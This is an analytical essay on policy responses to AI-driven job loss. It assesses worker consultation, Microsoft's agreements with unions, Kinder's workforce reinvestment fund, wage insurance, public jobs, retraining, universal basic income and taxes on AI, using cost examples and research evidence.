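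But the business case has a bigger problem, which more patience would not solve. Workers who help improve the software can help eliminate their own jobs. Suppose the handlers' suggestions improve it so much that 70 people can do the work instead of 80. The insurer benefits from involving its staff, as the business case predicts, because it saves another $700,000 a year, but it does so by needing ten fewer people.

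Some workers anticipate this. Kochan and colleagues found that some worried employers would use what they said to take away their jobs, and New America adds that non-union employees may fear retaliation for raising concerns. One AI expert told the MIT group that when a colleague who had built a better tool for detecting breast cancer could not understand why radiologists weren't interested, she pointed out that it could replace all of them.

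An employer can try to win trust by promising that nobody will lose a job. A labor representative asked for roughly this in the MIT interviews: room to experiment, a share of the gains, and another position for anyone whose work the software takes over. But the promise is most valuable to the insurer before the handlers have explained how they do their work, and afterward the insurer has less reason to keep it. The handlers could enforce the promise if it were in a union contract, but usually not if a manager only made it at a staff meeting.

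The business case therefore gives a firm good reason to consult the workers it plans to keep, but little reason to protect anyone else. Kochan and colleagues treat fair transitions as a separate stage and say it is an open question how workers without a union would get the protections that unions negotiate.

### What AI developers have agreed to

Employers can only choose among the tools that developers sell. An investor told the MIT group that most of the AI development they saw was meant to replace labor, not augment it. Union contracts rarely apply to developers. A Hollywood labor leader observed that the 2023 deal covered the eight biggest employers in the industry but not OpenAI, Microsoft or Facebook, which were building the technology.

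As an example of a promising collaboration, Kinder and her colleagues pointed to the partnership that Microsoft (2023) announced with the AFL-CIO, a federation of 60 unions representing 12.5 million workers. Microsoft would teach labor leaders and workers about AI, let them give feedback directly to its developers, and work with the federation on public policy. It also agreed to a framework for staying neutral when AFL-CIO unions tried to organize its employees. Kochan and colleagues, writing the same month, called the agreement a major breakthrough.

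The feedback began with a two-day summit at Microsoft's headquarters in 2024, which was closed to the press. GeekWire's *Unions finally get a foot in the door at Microsoft* reports that leaders of unions for teachers, nurses, electrical workers and others attended. When asked how workers would influence products, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, cited work with the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) on automating basic tasks, such as turning Word documents into PowerPoint slides. This may save teachers time, but it has little to do with job security.

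Two years later, the results Microsoft publicized were mostly training. Microsoft's *Putting AI to work with the building trades* (2026) reports that more than 1,500 instructors at union training centers had taken part in its AI literacy program, and announces free online courses for apprentices and experienced tradespeople. It also mentions a teachers' academy with the AFT, but no product that changed because of workers' feedback. Training helps people use AI, but it gives them no say in whether their employer buys it. Arria's *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (2026) reports that by August 2026 some union leaders who embraced AI were facing resistance from their members.

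The neutrality pledge may matter more than the courses. When workers at ZeniMax, a video game company Microsoft owns, sought a union, Microsoft stayed neutral, according to Insurance Journal (2023). Microsoft had its own reasons to be accommodating, since it had announced its labor principles in 2022 while seeking regulators' approval to buy the game publisher Activision Blizzard for $68.7 billion. The pledge also covers only Microsoft's own employees, so it would not help the insurer's claims handlers if the insurer bought Microsoft's software.

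Kinder has asked AI developers for little, and in general terms. In her May 2026 essay, *The messy middle*, she criticizes Silicon Valley but doesn't tell developers what to build or how to sell it. In the Platformer interview a month later, she made proposals for employers and government but no specific request of the AI laboratories. The union leader Christy Hoffman made the most pointed demand, in the 2025 podcast by Hoffman and colleagues. She said that technology companies have a responsibility to promote collective bargaining, and that it makes no sense to promise progress for everyone while opposing unions.

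Starting with employers makes some sense, because a developer doesn't know the insurer's staff and can't find them new jobs. But developers decide which products to build and what terms to attach to them. Kinder could ask them to involve workers before a product's design is fixed, the stage the MIT group found they had no time for.

### Government as a test site

Kinder and her co-authors suggest that government could set an example as an employer. It employs about 24 million people, roughly one American worker in seven, and 80% of them work for states or local authorities. Government workers are far more likely to have a union than private-sector workers, so their employers often have a union to negotiate with. Government will also be a major buyer of AI software, which gives it influence over the terms. And public agencies, such as a city's benefits office, don't face competitors that could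 take their customers by cutting staff faster.

That last advantage limits what a private firm could learn from the example. A city that introduces AI without layoffs shows that it can be done when competitors aren't a threat, but the insurer has many competitors. Tight budgets can also push a city to cut jobs, even without competition.

A recent agreement for schools shows what organized public employees can win, although they negotiated it with a supplier, not their employer. In September 2026 the AFT, its New York City affiliate and Microsoft announced a privacy and safety standard for AI in schools. School districts can add it to their Microsoft contracts, which makes it legally enforceable. K-12 Dive reported that districts can do so from November 1 without renegotiating, and that only Microsoft had agreed to it so far. The union was still in talks with Anthropic and OpenAI.

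*Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026) describes the main terms of the 30-page memorandum. Microsoft may not train AI models on data from students or teachers, apart from specific safety-related data. It must notify schools of new features, let them decide whether to use them, and report data breaches within 72 hours. The memorandum also bars chatbots designed to act as students' companions. Under the training rule, Microsoft can't use teachers' lesson plans to build its next model, a protection that Hollywood's writers did not win for their scripts in 2023.

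The terms are looser than the AFT's announcement suggests. The union said that students could never be tracked, but Sparks lists tracking among the higher-risk functions that need additional review. Microsoft may also use usage data from its tools to improve its products once it has removed identifying details, and research shows that AI can often identify people from such data. Microsoft also made its promises to a body it had helped to set up. The memorandum's other signatory is the teachers' academy, which the AFT created in a $23 million partnership with Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI.

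The terms that the AFT and Sparks describe don't cover jobs, pay or class sizes, which teachers would have to bargain over with their own school districts. Michael Mulgrew, who leads the New York City union, supports both the new standard and the city's one-year ban on most student use of AI. He wants teachers already trained in AI to examine the tools before anyone considers lifting the ban. That would involve teachers while the city is still deciding whether to use AI at all.

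## How government should slow job loss, support workers and share the gains

Kinder's ideas for government are newer and less developed than her ideas about bargaining. She set most of them out in her June 2026 interview with Platformer, as categories she was still "playing with". She suggested that government should help keep people in work, repair the safety net, create good jobs if the market doesn't, and capture enough of AI's gains to pay for all this. She gave no budget for any of it. She starts with keeping people in work because she thinks the country is very bad at helping them once they lose their jobs.

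### Making it cheaper to keep people

Kinder would use taxes or regulation to encourage employers to keep or redeploy staff. She rejects "protectionist walls" and has not proposed a particular rule.

Government could try to slow job loss by changing the tax code, which Bill Gates argues "nudges you toward replacing people with machines", according to Fortune (2026). A Brookings survey of ideas for the AI transition includes correcting any such bias. An employer owes payroll tax of 7.65% on most salaries, so a claims handler on $70,000 costs the insurer another $5,355 a year. The insurer owes no such tax on software. But abolishing the tax for 20 handlers would save it only about $107,000 a year, and doing without them could save it $1 million, so the change might affect a close decision but not this one.

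The United States could charge employers more for layoffs. It already has a mild charge, because an employer's unemployment insurance tax usually rises when its former workers claim benefits. This charge applies without anyone having to establish whether software or a bad year caused the layoffs. But firms that expect to pay for layoffs become warier of hiring, which hurts graduates most.

### The workforce reinvestment fund

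For young people, Kinder proposes a workforce reinvestment fund. Sectors that cut young workers would have to pay into it, and they would get the money back only by offering some kind of white-collar apprenticeship. She has not specified the rate, the age limit, how far hiring must fall and from what starting point before a sector has to pay, or what counts as an apprenticeship. It is also unclear whether a refund would cover an apprentice's wages or just the training, and who would keep unclaimed money.

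Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan state senator, proposed a federal version of the fund in her 2026 campaign for the U.S. Senate. NOTUS's *AI Is Scaring American Workers. Mallory McMorrow Sees An Opportunity* reported in May that it would create professional apprenticeships in jobs that AI is unlikely to automate, paid for by a new tax on large corporations' use of AI. According to Transformer's *Do voters care about existential AI risks?*, companies that "automate away jobs" would pay into the fund, and a separate tax on tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies meter use, would support food aid and Medicaid. Neither outlet mentions a refund for firms that take apprentices, which is central to Kinder's version.

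The MIT economist David Autor polled the idea for Kinder, who told Platformer that it was "wildly popular" but gave no figures. Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* covered a poll that offers a rough check. In it, 69% of working-class voters supported taxing large companies that replace workers with AI and using the money for an unemployment fund, though this was the least popular idea in the poll.

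The two triggers raise different problems. If only companies that automate jobs must pay, someone has to prove that AI caused the job cuts. That will be very hard, as the economist Kathryn Anne Edwards told Platformer, and companies would stop volunteering the evidence. McMorrow cited Acrisure, a Michigan insurance company that announced more than 2,000 layoffs and attributed them to its growing use of AI. Under her plan, a company in that position would have a strong incentive to blame the economy instead.

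Kinder's trigger avoids this, because a statistician can count young workers in a sector without knowing why the number fell. But it can be unfair. If high interest rates halve hiring in banking, every bank pays, including one that kept its trainees, although that bank could presumably claim its money back. *AI Is Moving Fast*, from Citizens Union, describes an "AI Dividend" with an even broader trigger. It would start paying out when economy-wide measures, such as labor force participation, fell for long enough. That works for sending money to people, but it puts no pressure on a particular industry to hire beginners.

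Britain has tried something close to the refund half of the fund. Since 2017, employers have paid an apprenticeship levy of 0.5% of their wage bill above £3 million a year. They can draw the money back to pay for apprentices' training, but not their wages, and under the original rules they lost any money they hadn't used within two years. The levy has no trigger, so large employers pay it whether they are hiring or cutting jobs.

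Apprenticeship starts in England fell from about 495,000 in the year before the levy took full effect to about 376,000 in the year after. By 2023–24 they were down to about 340,000, and starts by people under 25 had fallen by roughly a third. The levy did not cause the whole drop, because the government also tightened the rules on what counted as an apprenticeship over the same period. But the money moved toward older and better-qualified people, since employers could spend it on existing staff and many used it for management courses. Kinder's fund would need a strict age limit and a rule that apprentices be new hires. Otherwise, the partners in her law firm could reclaim the money for their own business school courses.

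The British rate would also be too low to change many decisions. On the insurer's $7 million payroll, 0.5% is $35,000 a year. Suppose the charge were 2%, or $140,000, and the insurer could reclaim $35,000 for each apprentice it hired. It would recover the full charge by hiring four, and an apprentice paid $45,000 would cost it a net $10,000. That would strongly encourage the insurer to hire beginners, but the same scheme would pay firms that would have hired them anyway, and the insurer could still cut its 20 experienced handlers.

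### Wage insurance

For people who lose their jobs in spite of all this, Kinder says that wage insurance for older workers is "a must". It pays part of the difference when someone takes a job at lower pay:

payment = replacement rate × (old pay − new pay)

Kinder has not given a rate, cap or time limit for the insurance. The former USAID official in her essay would see her salary fall from $200,000 to about $80,000 if she became a teacher. If the insurance replaced half the loss, she would receive about $60,000 a year, which would bring her income to about $140,000 and reduce her pay cut from 60% to 30%.

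She would have received nothing under the wage insurance that the United States actually had. Congress created it in 2002 for workers displaced by foreign trade and let the wider program lapse in 2022. It also replaced half the loss, but in its final years it paid at most $10,000 in total over two years, and only to people aged 50 or over whose new job paid $50,000 or less. The Labor Department had to certify that trade had cost them the old job. The official was not quite 50, her teaching job pays too much, and the government, not trade, eliminated her position. Even without those three rules, $10,000 over two years would have covered about 4% of what she lost.

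A medical coder over 50 whose pay fell from $50,000 to $32,000 would have done much better. Half of her loss is $9,000 a year, but the cap would have reduced her two-year payment from $18,000 to $10,000. The old design suited workers with modest wages, and Kinder's call for something "a lot more generous" amounts to extending it to higher earners.

The best evidence on the program is *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), by the economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive. They compared workers who were just old enough to qualify when they lost their jobs with workers who were just too young, since the two groups should otherwise have been much alike. Those who qualified went back to work sooner and, mainly for that reason, earned more in total over the following years. The economists calculated that the program paid for itself through extra tax and lower spending on other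 benefits.

I don't expect that last result to carry over to professionals. The government recovered its money on payments of a few thousand dollars a year. To recover payments of $60,000 a year, it would have to get the official back to work much sooner. It would already be collecting less tax from her, since a single person's federal income tax drops from about $37,000 to about $9,000 with that fall in salary. She would also gain little by looking for something better while the insurance lasts, because each extra dollar she earns as a teacher reduces her payment by 50 cents.

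Wage insurance also does nothing for someone who can't find a job. Kinder writes that the laid-off semiconductor engineer who drove her to Menlo Park had used up his unemployment benefits after six months, couldn't afford to stay on his old employer's health plan, and was putting off a medical procedure. In *Resilient by Design*, Marinescu combines wage insurance with longer unemployment benefits and retraining for people displaced by AI. In another issue of Platformer, Edwards calls for overhauling unemployment insurance and helping people with the cost of moving. Both proposals would reach more people than wage insurance alone, and Edwards's doesn't depend on knowing whether AI caused the job loss.

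### Publicly created white-collar jobs

All of this assumes there is another job to take. If AI seriously disrupts white-collar work and the market produces only service jobs in its place, Kinder thinks government will have to provide good jobs itself. She compares this to industrial policy, which tries to create infrastructure jobs for men who lost factory work. She suggests that the white-collar version could pay people to work on social problems.

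Part of her reason is moral. Kinder has visited the Vatican twice, and she cites Pope Leo XIV's May 2026 letter on AI and related guidance on how essential work is. Catholic teaching holds that work matters to the person who does it, not only for what it produces or pays. That is a reason to prefer a $60,000 job to a $60,000 check, but a weaker one if the government invented the job to keep someone busy, because people can usually tell whether anyone needs what they do.

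Kinder said in June that "no one is really talking about" this, but several politicians have proposed something like it. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wants an AI tax to pay for a jobs program on the scale of Franklin Roosevelt's. In California, *Tom Steyer Unveils “A Jobs Guarantee for the AI Era” Plan*, from Steyer's campaign, promised good-paying jobs to workers affected by AI. The public may be receptive. In *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, Ramamurti reports polling in which Americans preferred a jobs guarantee to a universal basic income.

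Pay is the hardest detail, and Kinder leaves it open. With benefits worth 30% of salary, 100,000 jobs would cost $10.4 billion a year at $80,000 each, or $26 billion at the official's old salary. Higher pay would reduce the drop in income, but a public research post at $120,000 would also attract nurses and teachers who earn less, and Kinder's whole case depends on the country being unable to do without them. Restricting the jobs to displaced professionals would prevent that, but it would also bar a nurse from applying for a better-paid public job because she hadn't lost a job. Roosevelt's Works Progress Administration, which employed writers and musicians as well as builders, dealt with the problem by paying less than private employers and hiring mostly from the relief rolls, but few former consultants would consider a job on those terms a good one.

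Most public employment schemes aim to return people to private work, and their record is poor. In *What Works?* (2018), the economists David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber reviewed more than 200 evaluations of labor market programs and found that public jobs did little or nothing for people's later employment, and sometimes harmed it. If private employers no longer want financial analysts, however, a public job has to be judged by what it produces and how it affects the person doing it, and there is little evidence on either for professionals. Kinder says she wants her new organization to run experiments.

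### Retraining and the "claw machine"

Kinder is unenthusiastic about retraining, the most common proposal. In *The messy middle* she calls it one of the worst-performing kinds of labor market policy, and she thinks AI makes its main weakness worse. Retrained workers need jobs to move into, and if AI is eroding many kinds of knowledge work at once, the jobs with similar pay are disappearing while people train for them.

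Kinder sees two problems with the usual suggestion of skilled trades. Plumbers earn well partly because there are few of them, and the trades are already short of people to train newcomers. If training expanded enough to take in many former lawyers, plumbers' wages would fall. Older workers also have less time to recover the cost of retraining. Suppose the semiconductor engineer, five years from retirement, gave up a year of driving at $35,000 and paid $15,000 for a course. He would have four years to recover $50,000, so the new job would have to pay at least $47,500 a year for him to break even. He told Kinder he would need about $70,000 to get by in the Bay Area.

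People's own wishes matter too. In her October 2026 essay "Enough with the Human Claw Machine", Kinder argues against moving people into whatever jobs remain, which she likens to picking toys out of an arcade machine. As Neely summarizes the argument, an introverted auditor may not want to deal with customers all day. The essay isn't against retraining as such. Kinder interviewed an electrician's apprentice for whom it worked because the apprentice had chosen it.

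The evidence on retraining is more favorable than Kinder's view of it. Card, Kluve and Weber found that training programs do little at first but tend to raise employment two or three years later, a better record than that of the public jobs Kinder prefers. In an earlier paper, *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), Hyman estimated the effect of trade assistance, which was mostly training, by using the fact that some officials approved more applications than others. Workers who got the assistance earned about $50,000 more over ten years, though the advantage had faded by the end of the decade. In randomized trials of programs that train people for particular industries with local employers' help, Lawrence Katz and colleagues (2022) found earnings gains of 14% to 39% in the year after training. Those trials mostly enrolled low-wage workers, so the results are encouraging for a payroll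 clerk but provide almost no evidence about someone who used to earn $200,000.

Kinder also told Platformer that people are not asking for retraining. That may be true of those she interviewed, but Northeastern Global News reports on a multiyear study in which adults in the United States and Canada preferred retraining to the alternatives by a wide margin, across party lines. People may want retraining for others more than for themselves, but the finding is still a problem for a politics that starts from what the public is asking for.

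Most of the activity concerns training. Senator Mark Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* would set up a national board to support training and education. RAISE US, a nonprofit led by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, is starting with officials in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah and several large companies. Fortune (2026) reports that RAISE US intends to connect schools more closely to employers, so that laid-off people have better-paid work to go to. If the employers commit to hiring, this resembles the programs that did well in trials. RAISE US is also exploring changes to corporate taxes that would keep people in work, which is much closer to Kinder's first step.

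### The case against a universal basic income

Kinder argues that a universal basic income would either be too small to replace a displaced software engineer's salary, leaving the engineer as angry as before, or big enough to remove everyone else's reason to clean hospital floors or police the streets. She accepts that people would need full income replacement if machines did all the work, but while machines do only some of it, she thinks the answer "has to be targeted at the displaced."

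The second half of the dilemma is overstated, because a universal payment goes to people whether or not they work. With a UBI of $12,000, a hospital cleaner who earns $35,000 has $47,000 before tax if she works and $12,000 if she doesn't, so she gains the same $35,000 from working as she would without the UBI. She might still cut her hours because she needs the money less, and the taxes that pay for the scheme might discourage her further, but only evidence can show by how much.

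In the largest recent American trial of cash payments, Eva Vivalt and colleagues (2024) gave 1,000 low-income people $1,000 a month for three years and compared them with 2,000 people who got $50 a month. The larger payment reduced the share of people working by about two percentage points and the average working week by a little over an hour. Alaska has paid every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend had no effect on overall employment, although more people worked part-time.

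Those sums are far below what Kinder has in mind. Lottery prizes come closer. Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote (2001) studied Massachusetts lottery winners paid in yearly installments, often tens of thousands of dollars for 20 years. On average, they cut their earnings by about 11 cents for each dollar of prize money. That is a real reduction, but most of them kept working. A lottery makes only a few people richer, so it can't show what happens when every cleaner in a city gets the money at once. Some would quit, and hospitals would have to pay the rest more. Kinder counts those higher wages as a cost, though she argued throughout the pandemic that essential workers deserved higher pay.

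The other half of her argument is much stronger. A check of $150,000 for each of roughly 270 million adults would cost about $40 trillion a year, more than the American economy produces. The affordable version, at $12,000, would cost over $3 trillion and bring the former official's income to $92,000. It would help the cleaner far more than the professionals whose anger worries Kinder. So a UBI in this period would probably neither achieve what she wants nor destroy the labor market.

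She also asks how long people earning $40,000 to $60,000 would put up with permanent checks for a $200,000 engineer who does no work. The question is fair for targeted payments, but under a UBI the people on $40,000 would get the same check as the engineer. Her own wage insurance, by contrast, could pay the former official $60,000 a year while a teacher in the next classroom, on the same salary, gets nothing. That payment may be easier to defend than the engineer's because the official would be working. Marinescu's plan combines insurance for displaced workers with a small universal payment. A tax on the digital sector would fund the payment, which government could raise if work became scarce everywhere.

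### Who would pay

Kinder says that even modest measures need new revenue, and that part of AI's surplus should pay for apprenticeships, health care and good jobs. She hasn't chosen a tax. A token tax is the favorite among politicians and has some support in business. Gates backs one, and Fortune reports that Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, would accept a 10% tax on his company's token use. If American companies spent $200 billion a year on AI, a 10% tax would raise $20 billion, enough for about 190,000 of the $80,000 public jobs.

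A token tax applies equally to a nurse's note-taking tool and to software that replaces a claims department. It is also harder to collect from a company that runs a free model on its own computers. Casar wants the tax both to slow job loss and to pay for jobs, but these goals partly conflict, because a tax that persuades companies not to automate raises less money.

Public ownership is the main alternative. Platformer reports support in both parties for a sovereign wealth fund that AI companies would pay into. In Ramamurti's polling, the most popular answer to who should own robots and AI systems was all citizens equally. Such a fund pays out only as fast as its assets grow, so it would do little for people who lose their jobs in its first few years.

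Kinder doubts that the wealthy will agree to any of it. She doesn't defend the design of a proposed California tax on billionaires, but she notes that the Google co-founder Sergey Brin moved to Nevada and put tens of millions of dollars into fighting it. Washington had also just cut Medicaid and food aid, even though the country had never been richer. She asks why anyone should expect generosity later if people behave this way while mass job loss is only a forecast. Other countries could also invite the billionaires in. The AI industry is already spending on elections. Its largest political action committee, Leading the Future, had put roughly $14 million into House races by mid-May 2026, according to NOTUS.

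Some of her proposals are more vulnerable to this than others. Employers would finance the reinvestment fund and could earn their money back, so Congress would have to approve it only once and the Treasury would spend little on it afterward. Wage insurance for professionals and public jobs at professional salaries would cost tens of billions of dollars every year, and would cost the most when high earners, who pay much of the country's income tax, are losing their jobs.
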